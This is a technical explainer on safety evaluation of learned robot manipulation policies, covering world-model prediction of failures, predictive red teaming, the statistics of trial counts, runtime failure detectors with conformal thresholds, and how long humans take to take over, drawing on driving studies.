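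After a large version of the world model DreamDojo was fine-tuned on recordings of a humanoid, its videos showed the robot completing 92% of normal tasks. When the robot's actions should have caused failure, the videos showed the failure only 12.8% of the time. For a smaller version, the same fine-tuning raised completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures shown from 48.7% to 23.1%. A developer who adapts a world model to a particular kitchen using only successful demonstrations may therefore make it worse at predicting failures, which is what a safety evaluator needs it to do.

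*DreamTrue* (2026) found the same bias in a baseline model, whose videos showed tasks being completed even after the grasp had failed. Further training on the consequences of different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

A world model can estimate a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 20 simulated two-armed tasks with five policies. The model that tracked success best had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator's success rates, but only 0.052 for the stage at which policies failed. Repeating the runs in the reference simulator gave 0.903 for stages, so chance variation explains little of the gap. The stage matters a great deal for harm. A robot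 that drops a bowl of hot soup halfway across the kitchen can scald somebody, but a success rate counts that the same as failing to reach the bowl.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also looked for small scene changes that make a policy much less reliable. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change in success rate.

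A world model's technical settings can also affect how it ranks policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked two well-known policies, Octo and OpenVLA, in the reverse of their real order when they generated each video in only two refinement steps. In a check on 48 real recordings, half of them failures, the study's automatic judge mistook six failures for successes and made no other errors.

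Veo predicted too little success and several other models predicted too much, so no single correction works for all of them. Before using a world model to assess safety, an evaluator should give it action sequences known to break or drop something in the real kitchen and count how often the generated video shows the harm. If half the videos fail to show it, rollouts without visible harm are weak evidence that a policy is safe. Marking where each video first becomes physically impossible also helps, as *PiL-World* (2026) does to measure how much of a rollout is usable. Events after that point can at most suggest another test.

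### Searching for conditions that break the policy

Red teaming means searching for conditions in which a system fails. Predictive red teaming does this without running the robot in those conditions. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an image editor changes the starting scene, and an anomaly detector uses data from the policy's normal runs to estimate how much the policy's performance will drop.

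The detector gives each scene a strangeness score and flags scenes above a threshold, which is chosen to limit false alarms. Suppose the evaluator scores 100 normal scenes and sets the threshold so that about 5% of new normal scenes will exceed it. If 60% of scenes with a wet counter exceed it, the wet counter should be tested more closely. This check is quick because it needs only the first images, but the score doesn't measure danger. A harmless pink tablecloth may score very high, and a hand beside a familiar door handle may barely change the score.

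Generating the whole rollout gives more direct evidence. Choromanski and colleagues had a language model propose scenes containing a hazard, and kept only those where the danger depended on both the instruction and the image. In one generated rollout, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot was told to close a laptop and shut it on a pair of scissors. The team recreated the scenarios with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

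Of the world-model studies here, this study comes closest to validating predictions of harm. It shows that the method can find real hazards, but it gives examples rather than counts, so we can't tell how many generated hazards were false or how many real ones the search missed. The study also didn't measure how hard the gripper pressed.

A search also can't estimate how often harm will happen. If 50 of 1,000 generated scenes end badly, the 5% reflects how strongly the search was steered toward failures. To get a rate, the evaluator needs to know how common each condition is in use. Suppose someone reaches for the handle in one of every 1,000 door openings logged in the kitchen, and the robot hits a dummy hand in 60% of tests of that condition. That condition alone adds 6 collisions per 10,000 openings, or one about every five and a half months at ten openings a day.

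### How much a clean record proves

Random trials in ordinary conditions can bound the rate of harm, but they do so slowly. The $3/n$ rule for a clean record is an approximation. For $n$ independent trials without harm, the exact limit at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column below gives the corresponding limit if one trial does harm.

| Trials | Upper limit with no harmful trial | Upper limit with one |
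|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A policy that hurts someone in one of every eleven rollouts could still complete 30 trials, a respectable number for a robotics paper, without injuring anyone. To show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no injuries. At two minutes each, including the reset, those trials would take 1,000 hours.

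The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten kitchen layouts with 30 repeats each, and the layout alone determines whether the arm hits something. Then there are only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. Varying the layout every time takes more effort but gives much more information.

The trials must also resemble the robot's actual use. If all 300 took place in daylight and a fifth of the real work happens in the evening, they put no upper limit on the rate of harm in the evening, and an overall rate as high as 21% would be consistent with the data. Lighting can change a policy's behavior considerably. In Cowling's experiments, the same diffusion policies left their starting position in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

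The trial count should restart at zero for each new model version, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four policies' held-out errors differed by about 1%, but in ten rollouts each, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10. Changing the chunk length, the speed or the camera position can matter just as much, so the count should restart after those changes too.

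Testing many versions of a policy makes it more likely that a dangerous one will pass by chance. A policy that does harm in 5% of rollouts has a 21% chance of completing 30 trials without doing any. If a developer tests ten equally dangerous versions and keeps any that do no harm in 30 trials, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will pass. A version that passes therefore needs a fresh set of trials, fixed in advance.

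The same arithmetic applies to simulated trials, but the limit it gives is for the simulator. Thirty thousand simulated rollouts without harm show that harm is rare in the simulated kitchen. How well that result carries over to a real kitchen depends on whether anyone has compared the damage the simulator predicts with real damage.

### Deciding whether the robot may move

The evaluator should first freeze everything that affects the robot's behavior, including the model weights, chunk length, speed and controller settings, and write down the harm thresholds. The evaluator should then test the evaluation tools on action sequences already known to cause damage, before using their results to make decisions.

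| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A simulated rollout exceeds a harm threshold or hits a simulated person | Stop |
| In replay, the predicted path reaches a hand or a fragile object | Stop |
| Red teaming finds harm under conditions that could plausibly occur | Stop, unless a physical barrier can rule those conditions out |
| A generated video shows harm only after it has become physically impossible | Recreate the scene in a physics simulator before deciding |
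| The tools miss harm that the evaluator knows to be real | Treat clean results as no evidence, and fix the tools |
| The policy often fails, but without harm | A guarded trial is allowed, if it would be useful |
| Every test is clean and the tools passed their own test | Allow a guarded trial only |

"Stop" means that the policy doesn't move the real arm until someone has found the cause, changed something and repeated all the tests on the new version. One harmful rollout in thousands is enough to require a stop, because the simulator may understate how often the harm would happen. If the cause is a fault in the simulator, such as a jug that starts out overlapping the counter, the evaluator can correct the simulator and rerun the test. The evaluator should never overrule a stop because held-out error is low. High held-out error is a reason to check for a broken training run, but it doesn't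 show that the policy is dangerous.

A guarded trial needs the same precautions as a perturbation test on a real arm: unbreakable objects, nobody within reach, and low limits on speed and force. The force limit should be too low for the arm to bend the hinge. A person watches with a stop button. The first rollouts should repeat scenes from the simulator so that the evaluator can compare the measured forces with the predicted ones. If the measured forces are clearly higher, the simulated results are no longer evidence that the policy is safe, and the trial should end.

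Thirty clean guarded trials don't justify removing the guards. The true harm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and the trials don't test how the policy behaves at full speed or with a person nearby. The evaluator should relax one limit at a time, beginning with those that protect objects, and start a new count after each change. If the tolerable injury rate is one in 10,000 or lower, trials alone will almost never show that the policy meets it, so the limits that protect people have to stay in the hardware.

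## Detecting failure while the robot is running

A policy that has passed its guarded trials will still meet situations that nobody tested. Developers therefore often add a failure detector, a program that monitors each rollout for signs that failure is likely. Each time the policy chooses actions, the detector calculates a score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Detectors differ mainly in what the score is based on, and every kind of score misses some failures.

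### Disagreement and changes of plan

Many policies use random numbers to generate actions, so they can produce several action chunks from one observation. A detector can measure how much these samples differ, for example by calculating the variance of each number in the chunk across the samples and adding the results. The total is small if ten samples all bring the gripper to the door handle, but large if five pass a glass jug on the left and five on the right, even though both routes may be safe. A developer can also train several policies on the same demonstrations and measure how much their actions differ.

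*SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for VLAs, reports that π0 took about one and a half times as long to produce ten samples as to produce one. Some VLAs choose each action from a list of options with known probabilities, so a detector can treat a low probability as a sign of doubt without drawing extra samples. In the same tests, scores based on these probabilities ranked a failed rollout above a successful one only 54% to 62% of the time on held-out tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

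Disagreement signals can miss a frozen camera. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, froze the image in ten rollouts of a surgical robot inserting a shunt, a small tube. Neither the spread of sampled actions nor the disagreement among three policies triggered an alarm in any rollout. All the samples and policies used the same outdated image, so there was little to make their actions differ.

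Another signal is a change of plan between successive chunks. If a policy predicts 20 actions and executes 10, the 10 unused actions cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare the gripper positions that the two chunks predict for those moments:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p^{\text{old}}_{i,d}-p^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\right|\right)$$

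Here $n$ is the number of overlapping actions, $p_{i,d}$ is the predicted position along axis $d$, and $v_d$ is how far the new chunk moves the gripper along that axis during the overlap. A minimum value for $v_d$ prevents huge scores when the robot is nearly still. If the chunks differ by 6 mm along every axis while the gripper moves 12 mm, the score is 0.5. If the gripper moves 120 mm, the same difference gives a score of 0.05. The software averages the score over time because a single change of plan is often harmless.

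*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an earlier detector, Sentinel, which compares many sampled chunks instead of one pair. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

Consistency scores tend to miss a robot that repeats the same failed grasp, since each new chunk of actions agrees with the last. They also require consecutive chunks to overlap, so they don't work if the robot executes every chunk to the end.

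### Unfamiliar images and unexpected changes

A detector can also check whether the robot is in a familiar situation. A neural network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector measures how far they are from the features of the training data. One standard measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

where $f$ is the current list of features, $\mu$ is the average list in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary individually and together. With a single feature, $d^2$ is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. If the feature averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 5, a value of 65 gives $d^2 = 9$.

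VLA-FAIL computes this distance from features in the policy's last layer, uses it as its second score, and raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 predecessor by Chen Xu and colleagues, instead trains a separate network to estimate how typical the features are.

An unfamiliar tablecloth can cause a false alarm, but missing a real failure is more dangerous. Huang and colleagues made a simulated robot's movements drift sideways while it handled a ring. A score adapted from FAIL-Detect raised no alarm in any of the 20 rollouts with either of two cameras, probably because each image looked ordinary on its own.

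The failure detector FoMo-FD checks how the scene changes. It uses a world model, trained only on successful demonstrations, that learns what the camera should show after a short series of commanded movements. The model turns random noise into a plausible description of the next image. To score a real image, the software runs this process backward to find the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared distance from that noise to the center of the noise distribution, so surprising outcomes score higher than ordinary ones.

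FoMo-FD detected all 20 sideways drifts with a camera on the robot's wrist, but only one with a fixed camera. Huang and colleagues also suggest that its score may weaken when the situation is already abnormal at the start of the short window the model uses. In one task, the fixed-camera version detected only 3 of 20 failures caused by unfamiliar starting positions.

### Signals inside the policy

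A VLA's internal activations are the numbers its layers compute while turning images into actions. SAFE trains a small classifier to distinguish the activations in failed rollouts from those in successful ones. A detector can also use the activations to estimate how much of the task remains.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, take the second approach. They label step $t$ of a successful demonstration of length $T$ with the fraction still to come, $1 - t/T$, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict it. During a rollout, the score is

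$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1-\frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the predicted fraction remaining and $\bar{T}$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If $\bar{T}$ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. A prediction of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is behind schedule.

As long as the predicted fraction remaining is at most 1, this score is at most $t/\bar{T}$, so with a threshold of 0.3 the detector can't raise an alarm for at least the first 30% of the average task length. The detector also misses a robot that works too fast. If the policy slams the microwave door open in half the usual time, the score is negative, and Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately don't penalize being ahead of schedule.

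Failures in pouring coffee beans are hard to detect from activations in general. Beans can spill by chance during a normal movement, and the spill fills only a small part of the image. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left the pouring task out of the training data, one version of SAFE ranked moments after a failure above normal ones only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### A second model watching the video

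A vision-language model can classify from video whether the robot is succeeding at its instruction. It doesn't need access to the policy, and it can use the meaning of the instruction, which the other signals reflect only indirectly.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model in this role. The model took 2.3 seconds per judgment, long enough for a hand moving at half a meter per second to travel more than a meter. The paper's own detector took a millisecond and had a balanced accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for the model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't.

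Huang and colleagues gave descriptions of the surgical tasks and their possible failures to the same model. It detected about a fifth of failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% to 16.2% of successful rollouts, depending on the camera. In 20 rollouts where the robot dropped a needle, it raised an alarm once with the fixed camera and never with the wrist camera. Small objects and slow responses may become less of a problem as these models improve, but a frozen camera would still send the video model the wrong picture.

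### The policy that is confidently wrong

Suppose a robot has opened the microwave in this kitchen hundreds of times, and someone now asks it to open the drawer. The policy ignores the instruction and opens the microwave, as in the shortcut tests. The images are familiar and successive chunks agree. Several policies trained on the same recordings would probably make the same mistake, and the predicted progress may be on schedule for the wrong task. A detector that relies on signs of uncertainty or unfamiliarity would miss this failure.

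Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases. In their mixer task, which depends on the written instruction, VLA-FAIL detected only 33% of π0.5's failures. Measuring the spread of sampled actions detected 77%, so the policy was evidently uncertain in many of the failed rollouts. Using several signals can therefore help, but none would reveal an error that leaves the policy's behavior looking normal.

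If the labeled failures include this kind of mistake, a classifier might learn to recognize the activations that occur when the policy chooses its task based on the kitchen scene instead of the instruction. An evaluator can check this by running the contradictory-instruction test with the detector on and counting how many wrong-task rollouts trigger an alarm.

### How SAFE works

SAFE takes features from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions. That layer produces a separate list of numbers for each part of the output, so SAFE combines the lists into one list $e_t$ per decision, for example by averaging them.

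One version of the detector passes $e_t$ through a small two-layer network $g$, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and adds up the results so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_k)\big)$$

The score is a running total, so if the first three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.2. Because the score can only rise, the threshold has to change over time. A second version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

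To train the detector, developers run the policy many times and label each whole rollout as failed ($y=1$) or successful ($y=0$). The first version minimizes the sum of a penalty $L$ over all the rollouts:

$$L = \begin{cases} \sum_t (t-s_t) & \text{if } y=1 \text{ (failed)} \\ \sum_t s_t & \text{if } y=0 \text{ (successful)} \end{cases}$$

The first line pushes the scores of failed rollouts up toward $t$, the highest possible score at step $t$, and the second pushes the scores of successful rollouts down toward zero. Nobody has to mark when the failure began. Training typically takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

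The tests held out whole tasks, so the detector had to recognize failures on tasks it had never trained on. In the real-robot test, a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST performed 13 tasks, including closing a door and putting a knife on a plate. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each task and repeatedly chose three tasks at random to hold out.

| Test | Tasks used in training | Held-out tasks |
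|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four combinations of policy and benchmark | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

Each percentage is the chance that SAFE's simpler version ranks a failed rollout above a successful one. On the held-out real tasks, it scored 64.2%, which was the best of the methods tested but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer should therefore collect labeled rollouts of the actual task before relying on SAFE in a kitchen.

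In the simulated tests, the detector could also have succeeded just by measuring time. In one benchmark, successful rollouts ended as soon as the robot finished and failed ones ran to the time limit, so elapsed time alone would have distinguished them perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by comparing the scores at the same step for every rollout of a task. Anyone testing a detector on a new robot needs a similar correction.

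SAFE often raised its alarm before a person watching the recording would have intervened. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. An alarm that early must be based mainly on the starting scene and the instruction, so it can warn that the robot will probably fail but can't identify the movement that goes wrong. The comparison with human timing also depends on how people marked the failures. They waited a few seconds before marking a policy as stuck, and they marked the end of a promising attempt if it ran out of time.

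### Setting the threshold with successful rollouts

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate $\alpha$. The simplest version records the highest score in each of $N$ successful rollouts and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine successful rollouts have peaks of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.9, and the developer accepts false alarms in 20% of successful rollouts. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the threshold is 2.6.

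The nine recorded peaks divide the range of possible values into ten intervals. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to fall in any of them. Only the top two intervals lie above 2.6, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10.

Huang and colleagues used 19 successful rollouts per task and $\alpha = 5\%$, which makes the threshold the highest of the 19 peak scores. A 1% limit would require at least 99 successful rollouts. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek vary the threshold over time, based on the average score at each step and how much successful rollouts usually depart from that average.

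The guarantee limits only the chance of a false alarm in a new successful rollout, and it holds only if that rollout and the calibration rollouts are interchangeable. A different kitchen, task or policy version can break that condition. When SAFE applied thresholds set on familiar tasks to held-out ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

The limit also applies to the average over all the sets of rollouts the developer might have collected. With 19 rollouts, the threshold will falsely flag more than 10% of successes if none of the 19 comes from the highest-scoring 10%, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. More calibration rollouts make such a threshold less likely.

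Calibrating a detector on successful rollouts can limit false alarms, but not missed failures. Even a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee. With a fixed camera, FoMo-FD raised no false alarms in 80 successful rollouts but detected only 46.2% of 320 failures. With a wrist camera and the same calibration procedure, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised two false alarms.

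### Comparing the newer detectors

The detectors need different data, which may decide the choice before accuracy does.

| Detector | Failed rollouts needed | Successful data needed | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Yes | Rollouts | Policy's internal features |
| Hide-and-Seek (May 2026) | Yes | Rollouts | Policy's internal features |
| VLA-FAIL (June 2026) | No | Fine-tuning data, plus rollouts for the thresholds | Policy's internal features and action chunks |
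| FoMo-FD (July 2026) | No | Demonstrations, plus rollouts for the threshold | Camera images and commanded actions |
| Progress Probes (October 2026) | No | Demonstrations | Policy's internal features |

Most of these detectors need the policy's internal features or its training data, and someone who buys a finished robot may have neither. Collecting examples of failure can also be dangerous, so detectors that don't need them have a practical advantage.

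Accuracy figures from different studies aren't comparable, because the policies, tasks and thresholds differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues made a fair comparison of Progress Probes and SAFE by testing both on the same 600 simulated rollouts by π0.5, half of them failures. The table gives the share of failures each method had detected by different points in the episode, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms.

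| Detector | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

SAFE had 300 additional failed rollouts to train on. Its simpler version eventually detected the most failures, but its recurrent version detected more of them early. Neither detector would have done much to protect a hand in the door gap during the first quarter of the episode.

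On a real arm, with three of six tasks held out of training, Progress Probes ranked moments after a failure above normal ones 81% of the time, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect and 60% for SAFE's simpler version. The average for held-out tasks may be unreliable, however, because there were only 20 rollouts per task and the coffee-pouring results were odd. Progress Probes reached 84% on that task without training on it, but only 26% when the training data included it.

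Hide-and-Seek addresses a weakness in SAFE's labels. If a robot grasps a bowl correctly and drops it ten seconds later, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park and colleagues instead require only that the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest in a successful one by a margin $m$, which they do by minimizing

$$\max\left(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

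A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On two groups of real tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy on held-out tasks was 91.4% and 97.2%, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for SAFE's simpler version. SAFE did slightly better on one group of familiar tasks, 99.2% to 96.6%. These results are averages over false-alarm targets of 15% to 25%, and false alarms that frequent would be annoying in a kitchen. Neither Park and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the other team's detector, so their results don't show which detector is better.

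VLA-FAIL detected between 33% and 100% of failures, depending on the task, in tests of two policies on six real tasks. Each of its two scores had a threshold set for 5% false alarms on 20 successful calibration rollouts. Either score can trigger an alarm, so even perfect calibration would allow up to 10% false alarms. On a drawer task with π0.5, it raised false alarms in 33% of successful rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues attribute some of the low detection rates to single unusual rollouts in the small calibration sets, which pushed the thresholds up.

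On the same surgical rollouts, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of failures and the score adapted from FAIL-Detect detected 61.9%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. That rate comes from two false alarms in 80 rollouts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by moving the object or opening the gripper. The wrist-camera version of FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally, so 87.8% is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

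It detected failures an average of 0.98 seconds after they began, not counting those it missed. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the camera to 3.4 seconds for a needle in an unfamiliar starting position. On failures that both methods detected in time, the wrist-camera version was faster on average than each competing method. But a gripper moving at half a meter per second travels about 49 centimeters in 0.98 seconds. The other studies measure time as a fraction of the episode or define the start of a failure differently, so their delays can't be ranked with these.

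### Why most alarms can be false

Studies often test detectors on rollouts of which about half are failures. A robot that is nearly ready for use should cause danger much less often, so an alarm from the same detector would be less likely to indicate real danger.

Suppose 1% of rollouts are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 rollouts there are 100 dangerous ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of alarms that are correct is

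$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 15\%$$

The detector misses the other 10 dangerous rollouts, or one in ten. If the robot opens the microwave ten times a day, the person in charge gets an alarm about every other day, and about six of every seven alarms are false. The detector misses a dangerous rollout about once every 100 days.

If half of all rollouts were dangerous, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An evaluator who has only tested the detector on a balanced set can therefore badly overestimate how often its alarms will be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to about 65%, if the detector still caught 90% of dangerous rollouts. But a detector with a higher threshold usually catches fewer dangerous rollouts, and calibrating for a 0.5% false-alarm rate takes at least 199 successful rollouts.

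Unnecessary stops may be acceptable if stopping is safe and quick to undo. Missed dangerous rollouts matter more, because even a perfect response to every alarm can't prevent the harm they cause. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous rollouts can therefore reduce harm at most tenfold.

### A failure detector can miss harm

The base-rate example assumed that the detector flags danger, but SAFE and Hide-and-Seek train on labels for task failure. In GR00T's simulated microwave test, a perfect detector of task failure would have raised an alarm in the 8% of rollouts that failed, but not in the 88% that opened the door and damaged something.

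Training on those labels makes the problem worse. SAFE's loss would push down the scores in every rollout where the robot opened the door, even if it bent the hinge, so the detector would learn to treat a violent pull as normal. The developer would then set the threshold using successful rollouts, and any that scored high because the robot slammed the door would raise it.

Detectors that don't use failed rollouts can also miss dangerous behavior that appears in the demonstrations. If demonstrators slammed the door, a slam resembles the data an anomaly detector treats as normal and matches a world model's predictions. It may also put the robot ahead of schedule, so a check for slow progress wouldn't catch it.

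A developer could change this by setting $y=1$ for any rollout that exceeds a harm threshold, whether or not the robot finished the task, without changing SAFE's loss. The calibration rollouts would then have to be both successful and harmless. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly do this in their real tasks, where they count spilling coffee beans or pushing a spoon off a plate as failure. Those labels cover only the harms that someone wrote into the task, so a robot that placed the coffee bag perfectly while pressing on someone's hand could still count as successful.

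If 1% of rollouts do damage, 1,000 rollouts give only about ten examples of harm to label, so a developer would probably have to deliberately produce more, for example in a simulator. The developer should also mark when the harm happened, because if the labels cover only whole rollouts, a detector can score perfectly by recognizing the aftermath, such as broken glass on the floor.

Better labels don't help if the detector's inputs contain no sign of the harm, such as when the arm strains against a door that can't move any further. Adding wrist force or motor current to the inputs would help, and a simple force limit can stop the arm without a learned detector. But force sensing detects contact only after it has begun. It can keep a squeeze from getting worse, but may be too late to save a wineglass. Stopping before contact with a person still requires a proximity sensor.

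### Measuring the damage that alarms prevent

The main results for SAFE, Hide-and-Seek, VLA-FAIL, Progress Probes and FoMo-FD measure how well alarms match failed rollouts, not how much damage they prevent. The SAFE experiments let rollouts continue without intervention, and Huang and colleagues replayed recorded ones. In such tests, an alarm raised after a needle has fallen can count as a correct detection.

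In a simulator that scores damage, an evaluator could measure prevention directly by running every starting state twice with the same random numbers, once with the detector disconnected and once with its alarm stopping the robot. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts do harm without the detector. With it, 25 of those become harmless, but 5 previously harmless rollouts now do harm, perhaps because the robot stops with a hot pan over someone's lap. The detector has reduced harmful rollouts from 50 to 30. The evaluator should report the 25 and the 5 separately, since a gentler way of stopping might remove the 5 without changing the detector.

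## Handing control to a person in time

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it before the harm happens. In a handoff, a person takes control from the policy during a rollout, for example by pressing a stop button, teleoperating the arm or grabbing a steering wheel. All of these take time, and the robot usually keeps moving until the person acts.

### The time budget

A handoff can prevent harm only if

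$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the start of the danger until the detector recognizes it, and $t_{\text{alert}}$ is the time until the alert reaches the person. $t_{\text{person}}$ is how long the person takes to act, and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is how long the robot then takes to stop. $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the danger until the harm happens.

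Suppose a robot's hand is 25 centimeters from someone and moving toward them at 0.5 meters per second. It will make contact in half a second, so a person who needs two seconds to take control would be too late. At that speed, the hand would have to be more than a meter away when the danger began for the person to take control in time.

Two seconds is also optimistic. The surgical failure detector FoMo-FD took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm, and drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request. With 0.1 seconds each for the alert and the braking, the total is 3.9 seconds. In that time the hand travels almost two meters, which is farther than most tabletop arms can reach. Even if detection were instant, the total would be 2.9 seconds, so better detection alone wouldn't make handoff fast enough to protect people from being hit. Handoff is better suited to slower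 problems, such as an arm that is stuck or a pot that will boil over in a minute.

### How long people take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

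An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest people take, and they matter most here. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.3, nearly four in ten takeovers take longer than the mean, one in 20 takes longer than about 6 seconds, and one in 100 takes almost 9 seconds or longer. The lognormal distribution is an assumption, but Liang and colleagues report that measured takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses.

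The studies in the review suggest giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds in total to take control. From these suggestions, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers need an average of 6 seconds to complete their response after their first input, on top of the 2.65 seconds they take to make it. Pressing a stop button requires little of that extra time, but steering a robot arm away from someone's face requires much more because the person first has to work out where the arm is and which way it can safely move.

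*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers take control faster when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when the alert makes a sound or vibrates. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. Someone who hasn't heard a kitchen robot's alarm in three weeks lacks that practice and may take longer to respond than the laboratory figures suggest. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times.

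Even prepared people would be too slow for the robot hand. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two cars with driver assistance on a closed track. The two drivers, who were young, experienced and fully briefed, took over between 0.48 and 1.83 seconds after an obstacle warning. The fastest response would leave 0.02 seconds of the half second to detect the danger and stop the robot.

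The cars often gave less warning than the drivers needed. When a car drifted out of a curve, its lane-departure warning came only about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds before the car left the lane, and its lane-keeping function switched off at the same moment. Neither car recognized an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, so they gave no warning of these obstacles.

Li and colleagues propose minimum warning times of 1.87 seconds for steering and 4.12 seconds for braking. Both figures include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the drivers took over without a warning. The steering figure adds 0.47 seconds, the shortest warning considered. Because that number depends on the cars, not on how quickly people can react, it is weak evidence that 1.87 seconds is enough.

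They also describe a real crash in which a car entered a highway ramp at 111 kilometers per hour. Its assistance system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before the impact and switched off completely 1.75 seconds before, without a warning. The driver began braking and steering with 0.75 seconds left, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 kilometers per hour.

### Attention while supervising

Takeover experiments often give every driver the same side task, but people who supervise automation choose their own distractions and switch between them. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the tasks and how often 32 participants in a driving simulator switched between them, and found that both significantly affected how well people took over. A reaction time measured with one fixed distraction may therefore not apply to a supervisor who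 alternates between a phone and a conversation.

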